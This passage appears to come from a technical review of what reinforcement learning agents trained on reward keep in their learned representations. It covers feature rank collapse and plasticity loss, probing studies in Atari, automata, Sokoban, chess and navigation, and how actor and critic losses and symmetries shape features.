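Feature rank was higher in Pong, where points come often, than in Montezuma's Revenge. It collapsed most in QR-DQN, an agent that predicts many points of the distribution of returns. This fits the theory, because without reward all of those predictions have the same target of zero. In one run on a version of Pong without negative rewards, the representation collapsed early, and the agent made progress only after the representation had recovered.

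The team also tested *capacity*, the ability to fit new targets within a limited amount of training. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing the targets with new random ones 30 times. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting each new set, while the largest improved. In Atari agents trained with three DQN-type methods, the ability to fit random targets declined modestly in most of the games tested, including games with frequent rewards, where feature rank did not consistently fall. Capacity loss therefore doesn't always mean that the network has lost information.

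### Holding on to the initial features

Lyle and colleagues proposed a remedy called Initial Feature Regularization, or InFeR. It adds $k$ linear heads $g_i$ to the encoder and records what they output before training starts. An extra loss then keeps their outputs close to a scaled-up version of those initial values:

$$L_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

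In this formula, $\theta_0$ are the initial weights and $\theta$ are the current ones. The main experiments used 10 heads and $\beta = 100$, and multiplied the extra loss by 0.1. The targets are random functions of the observation and contain no reward or facts chosen by a designer. The encoder can reproduce them only if it continues to tell observations apart.

InFeR greatly improved the score on Montezuma's Revenge for Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. More surprisingly, it also helped Double DQN, a simpler variant that explores by taking occasional random actions and had never earned any reward in training. With InFeR, Double DQN overtook Rainbow without InFeR in the last 40 million of 200 million frames, even though Rainbow explores in a more sophisticated way. The difficulty evidently came from poor representations as well as poor exploration.

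InFeR improved Rainbow on average across 57 Atari games, but it slowed learning in some, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it. The narrower layer probably had too little room for both the initial features and the new ones.

Giving Rainbow the outputs of a separate, random network as extra features had little effect on its scores. InFeR therefore seems to work by changing how the whole encoder learns, not just by supplying random features.

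### Does a low rank stop learning?

Lyle and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a high enough feature rank appeared necessary but not sufficient for progress. Later work often treats capacity loss as part of *plasticity loss*, a general decline in a network's ability to learn. Some of that work contradicts the 2022 conclusion.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counterexample in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained 612 agents to control simulated bodies, mostly with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns both a policy and action values. In HalfCheetah, where the agent must make a two-legged body run, the critic's feature rank collapsed and more than three quarters of its units became almost inactive. The agents' returns still kept rising through 60,000 environment steps, even with 16 training updates per step.

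In other tasks, the failing runs had action values that grew without limit. On Walker2d and Ant, two walking tasks, the rate of growth early in training predicted which runs would fail. The fall in feature rank after learning began predicted failure about as well, while the share of inactive units predicted it no better than chance.

The collapse in HalfCheetah may still have hurt performance. Agents whose critics were periodically reset finished ahead in all six paired comparisons, and one run extended to 200,000 steps ended below half its best return. HalfCheetah also gives the agent a short list of joint positions and speeds as input, and a reward at every step. An agent that sees images and has not yet found any reward may depend more on a varied representation.

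Keeping rank high did not guarantee good performance either. Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, to the critic on Walker2d. Rank stayed high and none of 32 runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without normalisation. But in the pairs where neither run diverged, the normalised agents earned about a third as much reward as the unnormalised ones.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other causes of plasticity loss. One is a loss of rank in the matrix that describes how an update for one input changes the predictions for others. The other is that the latest of $k$ episodes makes up only $1/k$ of the stored data, so its contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion as $k$ grows. This second cause could make an agent slow to learn a new distinction even if its features have not degraded.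 Sampling recent experience more often improved learning in several kinds of agents.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead emphasises the curvature of the loss and notes that researchers have not agreed on a cause. The timing of plasticity loss also varies. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents with noisy observations and actions and found plasticity loss most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable TD learning was the main cause of failure.

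The 2022 measurements still show that features can collapse when reward is scarce, and InFeR's results suggest that preventing this can help. But a low rank alone doesn't show that an agent has stopped learning. Rank, whether high or low, also doesn't show which facts the features have lost, so finding that out requires probes for particular facts.

### What works against erasure

Irrelevant information survives mainly because the initial features are random, and the size of the initial weights affects how long it lasts. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes how networks that start with large weights learn almost entirely in the output layer. Their input weights barely change, so the hidden layer remains a random mapping of the input. With small initial weights, training reorganises the hidden layer around the task. However, *From Lazy to Rich* (2024)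 explains that even small initial weights can leave the features almost unchanged if some layers start with much larger weights than others.

Weight decay reduces this protection. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) suggests that strong decay soon forces a network to change its initial features, because the penalty applies to every weight regardless of its use. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with small initial weights and slight decay can settle on solutions with very few active units. Both studies concern supervised learning, where targets stay fixed within a task, so their results may not predict how long initial features last in a reinforcement learning agent.

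Wider layers give a representation more directions that the heads don't use, which fits the digit experiment, where larger networks did better. But training with wide layers can also diverge, as it did for Bu and colleagues' agents on Walker2d with layers of 2,048 units and large batches. Their agents didn't diverge with standard layers of 256 units and smaller batches.

Rich rewards make more properties relevant, so training encourages the encoder to keep them. In Atari games with frequent rewards, feature rank tended to rise early in training, presumably because the networks were learning to separate similar screens with different values. This does not require reward at every step. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks with a fixed sequence of stages and a separate small network for each. They prove that the network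 for a stage with no reward of its own can learn useful features from the next stage's predictions, even while those predictions are inaccurate. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly before the agent has found any reward. The features learned this way help predict value, so the result gives no reason to expect the encoder to keep irrelevant information such as wall colour.

A changing policy can add information to the representation or erase it. As an agent improves, it reaches new situations, where a previously irrelevant property may begin to predict value. In the linear model, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]$ is then no longer zero, and the value loss builds up the weight of that input along $w$. But the head also changes, and each new direction of $w$ allows training to erase another part of the representation. If $w$ stays at $(1, 0)$ for 5 time units and then moves to $(0, 1)$ for another 5, both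 components of the irrelevant column fall from 0.5 to about 0.003, even without weight decay. In most of the 57 Atari games, Rainbow's feature rank fell after the first 10 million frames, although its improving policy was presumably reaching a wider range of states.

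## What information is found in networks trained on reward alone?

Researchers test for particular facts one at a time, usually by training a linear probe on the frozen features.

### How to read a probe

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The lowest baseline is the score from always guessing the most common answer. If the corridor walls are red on 80% of days, a probe that always predicts "red" is right 80% of the time. An untrained network with the same design sets a higher baseline, because its random image filters preserve much of the picture. A trained encoder can beat guessing and still contain less readable information than it did before training, which only a comparison with the untrained network would reveal.

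Some researchers use the raw observation as a baseline instead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a network cannot add information to its input, only make existing information easier to use. If a probe does better on the network's features than on the raw input, the network has made the probed information easier to use.

A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss it. A more powerful probe might recover it, but a powerful enough probe can also compute the fact rather than read it from the network, so its success would be little evidence of how the network represents that fact.

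A probe can score highly on a fact that the agent does not use. The features may encode something that only correlates with the fact, or they may encode the fact but the heads may not use it. To test for use, researchers can edit the features along the direction the probe relies on and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit can push a network into a condition it never normally enters, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret.

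### What Atari agents' features contain

Shelhamer and colleagues, whose Atari agents relearned quickly after losing their output layers, also tested what information the remaining layers held. They froze the features that feed the policy and value heads, attached a new decoder, and trained it on three other tasks with data from the trained agent's play. The tasks were to classify the immediate reward as positive, negative or zero, to spot a screen swapped in from another moment, and to infer which actions the agent had taken between screens. For comparison, the team trained a whole network on each task. The table gives the score with frozen features as a percentage of the fully trained network's score.

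| Task | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Swapped screen | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Actions taken | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

The frozen features lost more than 30% in 14 of the 18 cases. Decoders trained on screens from random play did even worse, which suggests that the features suited the situations the agent usually met.

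The low figures for immediate reward are surprising, since these features were trained only on reward. One possible reason is that a value head predicts the total of future rewards, so the features don't have to encode when each one arrives. In the corridor with a toll, two states had the same action values even though their next rewards differed.

A fully trained network shows how well the design could do on each task. These results cannot establish whether training on reward removed information, because they don't include the features' performance before that training.

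*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about self-supervised encoders, but an appendix examines agents trained on reward. The team used annotated source code for 22 Atari games to find where each game stores facts such as the player's position, the ball's position and the number of lives left. They then trained linear probes to predict the stored values, which range from 0 to 255, from the features of a single screen. They scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often a predicted value is right with how often the probe finds a value when it occurs.

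The agents used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. After 50 million frames of training, their features had a mean F1 of 0.27. An untrained network with the same encoder design scored 0.38, and guessing the most common value scored 0.11. The PPO features scored lower than the untrained ones on 20 games, equal on Asteroids and higher on Tennis.

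The largest difference was on Montezuma's Revenge, where the untrained network scored 0.68 and the PPO agent 0.07, about the same as guessing. The agent averaged zero points in this game, and the theory of feature collapse predicts such poor features when every target is zero. The agents also averaged zero on Pitfall and Venture, and their features again did much worse than untrained ones. Without these three games, the means are 0.29 for PPO and 0.37 for the untrained network, so missing reward explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. On Breakout, where the agent averaged 580 points, its features scored 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the untrained network.

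Training on reward can also make the state much easier to read, as it did in Tennis. The PPO features scored 0.66 there, compared with 0.25 for the untrained network and 0.61 for an encoder trained directly on the correct answers. The paper doesn't explain why Tennis is different.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that other policies and models need testing. The Pong result is another reason for caution. The agent won 21 points, the maximum, so its network must have used the ball's position in some form. Yet its features scored 0.09, against 0.10 for the untrained network. The probe had to predict exact values, but an agent can return a ball using a rougher estimate, or one that a linear probe cannot read.

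The benchmark also combines facts that affect reward with facts that may not, and the appendix gives only one average per game for PPO. Training on reward often made the state harder to read, but these averages cannot show whether the facts that became harder to read were the ones that do not affect reward.

### Tasks with a known hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by using tasks whose true state and best possible reward can both be calculated. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it receives symbols.

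In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 1/2. Otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it has to keep track of the state itself. It earns a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end, and 0 otherwise.

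With $c$ as the chance that the agent chooses, the best possible chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left is

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[V(\delta(q,a), r-1)\big]$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows symbol $a$, and the average is over random symbols. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in a rewarded state and 0 in any other. In the parity task, an agent that chooses the last symbol can always succeed if it knows the current state. If the environment chooses, the chance is one half. The best possible success rate is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate. Allchin reports all rewards as a share of the best possible, a measure called *oracle-normalised reward*.

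A linear probe is then trained to predict the state from the agent's features. The *probe gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin also trained the same kind of network directly to identify the true state. The main design, a GRU (a recurrent network that carries a memory vector from step to step), did so perfectly on the test tasks, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a GRU trained on reward failed to represent the state, the cause was the training, not a lack of capacity.

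### Weak and strong optimisers

Allchin compared PPO with A2C, a simpler actor-critic method closely related to A3C. On parity, A2C did no better than random play, with a normalised reward of 0.66 and a probe gap of 0.01. PPO reached a reward of 0.79 and a probe gap of 0.13, well below the gap of 0.46 from training directly on the state.

The contrast was greater in a task where the symbols form a binary number and the agent earns its reward if the number is divisible by three. The hidden state is the remainder so far. A2C had a reward of 0.51 and a probe gap of 0.02, while PPO had 0.96 and 0.34. With five times as much training, A2C almost matched PPO on this task, but on parity it still did no better than random play. A probe may therefore find nothing because the learning method is weak or the training too short, and a stronger method might learn the state from the same reward.

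Larger divisors mean more remainders to track. For each divisor, Allchin compared PPO's probe gap with that of an agent that had an extra loss for predicting the true state:

| Divisor | PPO's normalised reward | PPO's probe gap as a share of the gap with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

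The decline is uneven, and results for the larger divisors varied widely between runs. For a divisor of 11, the extra loss raised the normalised reward by 0.43. The agent could have earned far more by tracking the remainder, but it did not learn to do so from reward alone.

### Machines that never forget

Difficulty depends on more than the number of states. Parity has two states and is hard, while a four-state task that rewards sequences without three zeros in a row is easy. Parity is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state, so a mistake in tracking the state never corrects itself. Divisibility by two also has two states, but it depends only on the last digit, so the agent can ignore all earlier digits.

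Allchin tested whether this property predicts failure by training PPO agents on 153 new, randomly generated automata, with five runs for each. An automaton failed the probe if the agents' features recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing:

$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{guessing accuracy}}{1 - \text{guessing accuracy}} < 0.5$$

Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, as did 20 of the 50 others. The property therefore helps predict failure, but its absence does not guarantee success. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures, so it is unlikely that the state was present in a form a linear probe could not read. The overall pattern held at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

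A possible explanation concerns how reward gives credit to early choices. In parity, one random symbol after the agent's choice makes even and odd equally likely. Unless the agent's later choices take that symbol into account, the final reward then contains no information about whether the early choice was good. Allchin proves that, for a policy that does not yet react to later symbols, the average training signal for a choice with $s$ steps still to come is at most proportional to

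$$\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states remains after one random symbol. For parity, $\sigma = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, so the limit halves with every step and falls to about 0.001 after ten. For divisibility by five, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, and about 37% of the limit remains after ten steps. Allchin proposes this as a possible mechanism, not a proof that learning must fail, because the limit need not apply once an agent starts reacting to what it sees.

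Permutation automata also occur in practical applications. Allchin extracted one with 20 states from the rule that checks the final digit of a product barcode. Agents trained on it earned little reward, and their features showed almost no sign of the state. Seven automata extracted from records of real administrative processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were not permutation automata, and agents learned all of them.

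### High reward without the state

Allchin rarely found agents that earned a high reward without representing the state. Among the 106 automata that failed the probe, the median normalised reward was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. This counts against the idea that training on reward routinely produces agents that succeed through shortcuts, without tracking the state.

Unlike an irrelevant feature such as wall colour, the hidden state in these failures usually mattered to reward, but the agent never learned to represent it well enough.

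Some agents chose badly even though the state was easy to read from their features. In a task that rewarded sequences ending in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the normalised reward was only 0.41. In a similar task, Allchin edited the features to indicate a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Across five training runs, this happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in a random direction. In two of the runs, the edits were no more effective than random ones, so there was no sign that those agents used the state, although a probe could read it.

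Allchin also tried prediction losses that need no labels for the true state. Predicting the current symbol did not help on parity or divisibility by three. For divisibility by five, Allchin added a second stream of symbols, each with a 10% chance of revealing the state and otherwise random. An extra loss trained the agent to predict each of these symbols before seeing it. The agent's normalised reward was 0.93 and its probe gap 0.47, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 when the stream was pure noise. But most of the improvement came from seeing the informative symbols, since the agent still reached a reward of 0.90 and a probe gap of 0.38 without the prediction loss. The loss helped more on sequences longer than those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

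In a small trial, Allchin gave the same tasks to Qwen2.5 language models. Training on text had already made the state partly readable by a probe on short sequences, and training on reward did not remove this information. In some runs, a probe could still read the state even when the reward fell below that of random play, but no model earned a high reward without representing the state.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

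Some agents trained on reward develop detailed representations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model to plan with. Its network had a grid-shaped memory that matched the board and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

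One set of linear probes learned to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another set learned to predict whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better on the agent's memory than on the raw board. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, as they would if the agent were improving a plan.

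The team also tested whether the agent used these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the memory to favour the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the three layers they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for edits using random directions. It pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

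Such plans are valuable in Sokoban because a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes obvious. The value of a push therefore depends on the routes still open to every box, and an agent that ignores those routes will lose reward. Bush and colleagues found features closely tied to the reward, but did not test whether the agent also represented facts that had no effect on reward.

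### Chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. They probed each layer at many points in training, using the raw board and random targets as controls. Many concepts became easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps. A linear probe on a middle layer of the trained network could explain more than three quarters of the variation in position scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Other probes could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate.

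*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts that were new to human players, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them.

A chess agent has good reason to represent things like threats, since missing one can lose the game. AlphaZero also had a richer training signal than an ordinary reward. Its value head learned from the result of each game, but its policy head learned from move probabilities produced by a search. The policy head covers 4,672 possible moves, compared with at most 18 actions in an Atari game, so many more outputs could shape the network's features.

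Even so, probes could predict some concepts, such as the difference in pieces between the two sides and the overall level of threats, much better from early layers of the trained network than from late ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either used this information and then discarded it, or converted it into a nonlinear form. The Atari tests covered only the features that feed the heads, so earlier layers of those networks may have contained more information.

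### Maps without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to navigate simulated houses without vision. At each step, the agents received only their position and heading relative to the start, and the position of the goal. Their reward depended on getting closer to the goal and reaching it. They succeeded 95% of the time in houses they had never visited.

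The agents' memory contained a rough map. A decoder trained to draw the open floor around the agent's path from it produced maps that overlapped the true floor plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained network. A linear probe also classified whether the last move had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor.

To test whether the map was useful, the team gave an agent's final memory to a second agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent took more direct paths than agents that started with a blank memory or one from an untrained network, scoring 13 percentage points higher on a measure of efficiency. It took shortcuts through places the original agent had never visited.

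However, the memory was selective. Decoders recovered positions on fruitless detours less accurately than positions on the rest of the route. These detours mattered little for reaching the goal, so this difference would be expected if reward determined what the memory kept.

The task encouraged the agents to build a map. They could not see walls, so they had to remember where they had hit them. They also could not rely on a memorised route, because each test took place in an unfamiliar house. Agents trained instead in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths and failed completely in any other house. The varied goals also bring the task a little closer to the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, although the goals were all of one kind.

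The evidence was much weaker for an agent with a depth camera. Maps decoded from its memory overlapped with the floor plan slightly less than those from an untrained network, 40.1% against 42.9%, but scored higher on a measure that weighted floor and obstacles equally, 61.8% against 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember its location.

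An agent may fail to learn spatial information that it needs. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ForageWorld, a simulated world where agents had to find food and water and avoid predators while seeing only a small part of the arena. Unlike the blind navigators, these agents did not receive their position as an input. Some were trained with an extra loss for predicting their position, which used the true coordinates as labels. Agents trained without this loss could not predict their position. They did as well as the others in small arenas but worse in large ones, where knowing their position would apparently have helped them earn more reward.

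## Do value losses and policy losses keep different information?

In actor-critic agents such as PPO, the policy loss and the value loss usually train the same encoder, but they do not require the same features. The information in the representation may therefore depend on which loss has more influence.

### An inspector on an assembly line

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. The run ends when no parts remain or when the agent accepts a defective one. Each level has its own number, order and specification of parts.

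The ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for parts it should accept and one for parts it should reject. The critic has to track how many parts are left. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and there is no discounting. With three parts left, an agent that makes no mistakes will earn 3, whether the next part is good or defective. If levels have up to five parts, the critic needs five internal states.

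The actor's two states leave out how many parts remain, and the critic's five leave out whether the current part is defective. Garcin and colleagues define an ideal representation as the smallest one that allows the lowest possible loss. By that definition, a shared encoder generally cannot be ideal for both the actor and the critic, even if it is large enough to hold both facts.

A DQN agent would need ten states here because it predicts a value for each action. With three parts left, accepting a good part is worth 3 and rejecting it is worth 2, while accepting a defective part is worth 0 and rejecting it is worth 3. Two states can have the same value but different best actions, so features that support only state values may not be enough to choose the best action, whereas features that support exact action values are.

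### Memorising levels

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that value prediction can make a policy worse in new environments. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels they have never seen.

Their example is a pair of levels from the game Ninja. Both begin with the same arrangement of objects, and in both the agent should move right. A trained PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening screen is worth 9.76 in the first level and 9.51 in the second. Nothing in the arrangement indicates which level is longer, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The value loss therefore encourages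 the encoder to register background colour, which has no bearing on the best action and may be misleading on a new level.

A PPO agent trained on 200 levels seemed to have memorised their lengths. During one Ninja level, its predicted value rose in almost a straight line, as the true value did, although the screen did not show how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Raileanu and Fergus also found that agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This correlation is weaker evidence, because training on more levels could cause both effects without one causing the other.

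Their remedy, DAAC, uses separate networks for policy and value. The policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour and so depends less on the length of the level. DAAC scored 162 on new levels, with PPO's score set to 100. In a test on four games, a version whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage did worse on new levels. This result supports their explanation more directly than the comparison with PPO, since both versions had separate networks.

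IDAAC, a variant of DAAC, trained the policy's encoder so that another network could not predict which of two observations came first in an episode. It scored 164 on new levels, and its difference from DAAC was well within the variation between training runs.

### Measuring what each encoder contains

Garcin and colleagues measured the difference directly, using *mutual information*. This is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another:

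$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero if the two quantities are independent. In these measures, $Z$ is the features at one step and $Z'$ is the features at the next. $L$ is the identity of the training level, $V$ is the return that followed, and $A$ is the action taken.

They trained PPO, a related method called Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), and a variant of PPG on Procgen and on four simulated control tasks with distracting background videos. They trained each algorithm with a shared encoder and with separate ones. The table gives PPO's Procgen results as changes from the shared encoder.

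| Information in the features | Measure | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two steps | $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

The assembly line example explains most of this pattern. Whether one part is defective is independent of whether the next one is, so the ideal actor's features at consecutive steps are unrelated. The critic's count of remaining parts falls by one at every step, so its consecutive features are closely related. But the count falls by one after any correct decision, so the action the agent took cannot be inferred from it.

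The two largest percentages describe changes from a small starting amount. Garcin and colleagues measured values of roughly 0 to 0.6 for consecutive states, compared with roughly 2 to 3.5 for level identity. Some of the change may also come from differences in the training schedules. The shared network trained on each batch of experience three times, the separate actor once, and the separate critic nine times. The comparison is with a trained shared encoder, not an untrained one, so it does not show which information training removed.

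The results are also relevant to whether an agent's features form a model of its environment. Garcin and colleagues prove that if the features contain as much information about actions and consecutive states as the full state does, then the current features and action are enough to predict the next features, without earlier ones. Separating the encoders moved the two measures in opposite directions in both, and their sum had no significant correlation with performance.

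### From level information to new levels

Garcin and colleagues also give a bound that links the actor's features to its performance on new levels. If $J_{\text{train}}$ is the average return on the training levels and $J_{\text{all}}$ the average over all possible levels, then

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{all}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $Z_A$ are the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is the width of the range that contains all possible values. With 200 levels and 2.5 units of information about level identity, the gap is at most $0.158D$. Cutting the information by 20% lowers the limit to $0.141D$. The actual gap may not shrink, since it may already be far below the limit.

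Removing all information about the level is often impossible. Some assembly-line levels have more defective parts than others, so even the ideal actor's two states give a slight clue to the level. The aim is to avoid adding information that the policy does not need. MICo, a loss that arranges features according to differences in value, added such information. When Garcin and colleagues applied it to PPO's separate actor, the features went from capturing 52% of the available level information to capturing 85%. Across the algorithms, applying MICo to the actor generally lowered performance.

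### How the critic changes what the actor sees

In the table, the separate actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared encoder's, which is puzzling because the separate actor was trained without a value loss.

The critic still affects the actor through the advantage in the policy loss. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor's encoder might have become better at extracting value information, or the policy might have led the agent to situations where the observations contained more of it.

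To test whether the encoder or the data had changed, the team divided the information in the features by the information in the observations. The actor captured 89% of the available value information with a shared encoder and 90% with a separate one, not a significant difference. The observations contained more value information when the encoders were separate. For PPO, the critic seems to have changed the data the agent collected without making the actor's encoder better at extracting value information.

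A loss that doesn't train the actor's encoder can still change what the actor learns, because it changes which states the agent visits. This influence can be harmful. Applying MICo to the critic usually increased the value information in the observations but generally lowered the agent's performance.

### States that mirror each other

Value learning can also group states that look different and require different actions. An *MDP homomorphism* describes when two such states are equivalent. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map $\sigma$ from states to the states of a smaller task, together with a map $\alpha_s$ that translates the actions available in each state $s$. The translation must preserve rewards and transition probabilities:

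$$R(s,a) = \bar R\big(\sigma(s), \alpha_s(a)\big), \qquad \sum_{s':\,\sigma(s')=z} P(s' \mid s,a) = \bar P\big(z \mid \sigma(s), \alpha_s(a)\big)$$

The bars mark the smaller task, and $z$ is any of its states. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) explains that matched state-action pairs have the same optimal value, and that an optimal policy for the smaller task translates back into an optimal policy for the original.

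In a grid of four cells with a goal in the top right corner, an agent in the top left cell should go right, and an agent in the bottom right cell should go up. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps these cells and also swaps "right" with "up". A homomorphism can therefore merge the two cells, but bisimulation cannot, because it does not translate actions and "right" reaches the goal from only one of them.

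Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested whether trained agents group states in this way. They built a maze, modelled on one used to study mice, with six two-way choices on the path to the goal. They trained DQN and PPO to solve it from images, using networks that differed only in their output heads. They then compared the features of every pair of states by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

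DQN gave similar features to states equivalent under the maze's symmetry, but not to states that merely had the same best action. PPO did the reverse. PPO's critic shared the encoder, so a value loss also trained those features, but the policy loss evidently influenced them more. Its value predictions were less accurate than DQN's.

Early in training, both agents' features became more alike for all pairs of states. Later, the similarity persisted mainly for the pairs that each method groups together. These patterns appeared before performance peaked.

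### Could something else explain the difference?

Some pairs of states are both symmetric and have the same best action, so grouping by one property might look like grouping by the other. In the maze, 2.4% of all pairs of states were symmetric, and 30% had the same best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also had the same best action, so DQN would represent some same-action states similarly even if it grouped states only by symmetry. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were symmetric, far too few to explain PPO's grouping.

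DQN also learns from a store of past play, while PPO learns only from recent play. To separate the effect of the data from that of the loss, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN, but from its current policy's play like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four choices and retrained DQN and PPO there. SARSA's features resembled DQN's, so the way the agent collects data does not explain the result.

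It is less clear that DQN had learned the symmetry itself. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping states by value produces the same pattern as grouping them by symmetry. DQN also can't merge two symmetric states completely if "right" has a higher value in one than in the other. Their features can be similar, but they must differ enough for the head to predict both values.

Results from two other games were weaker. Neither game has a known exact reduction, so the team compared states with their mirror images. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both agents grouped states by action, but only DQN also gave mirrored states similar features. In Pong, DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline. PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers, most strongly in the actor head.

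### Moving to another game

Halvagal and colleagues expected that features reflecting a task's symmetry would be more useful in another symmetric task. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output heads, and continued training on one of the other games for up to 20 million steps. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

Pretrained DQN agents finished with higher average scores than DQN agents trained from scratch in five of six pairings, though one of those gains was only 0.01 points. Pretrained PPO agents finished with lower average scores than their from-scratch counterparts in five of six. Many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. For example, DQN's score on Breakout rose from 4.2 to 4.9 after pretraining on Pong, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4.

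DQN's one clear failure was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where its average score fell from 11.8 to 5.9. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the direction of the symmetry changes between these games. This change alone does not explain the results, because the direction also changes between Breakout and Pong, where DQN improved slightly.

The experiment also compared whole algorithms, which differ in more than their features. The team describes the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and suggests testing the link by adding a loss that makes PPO encode the symmetry, then checking whether PPO's transfer improves.

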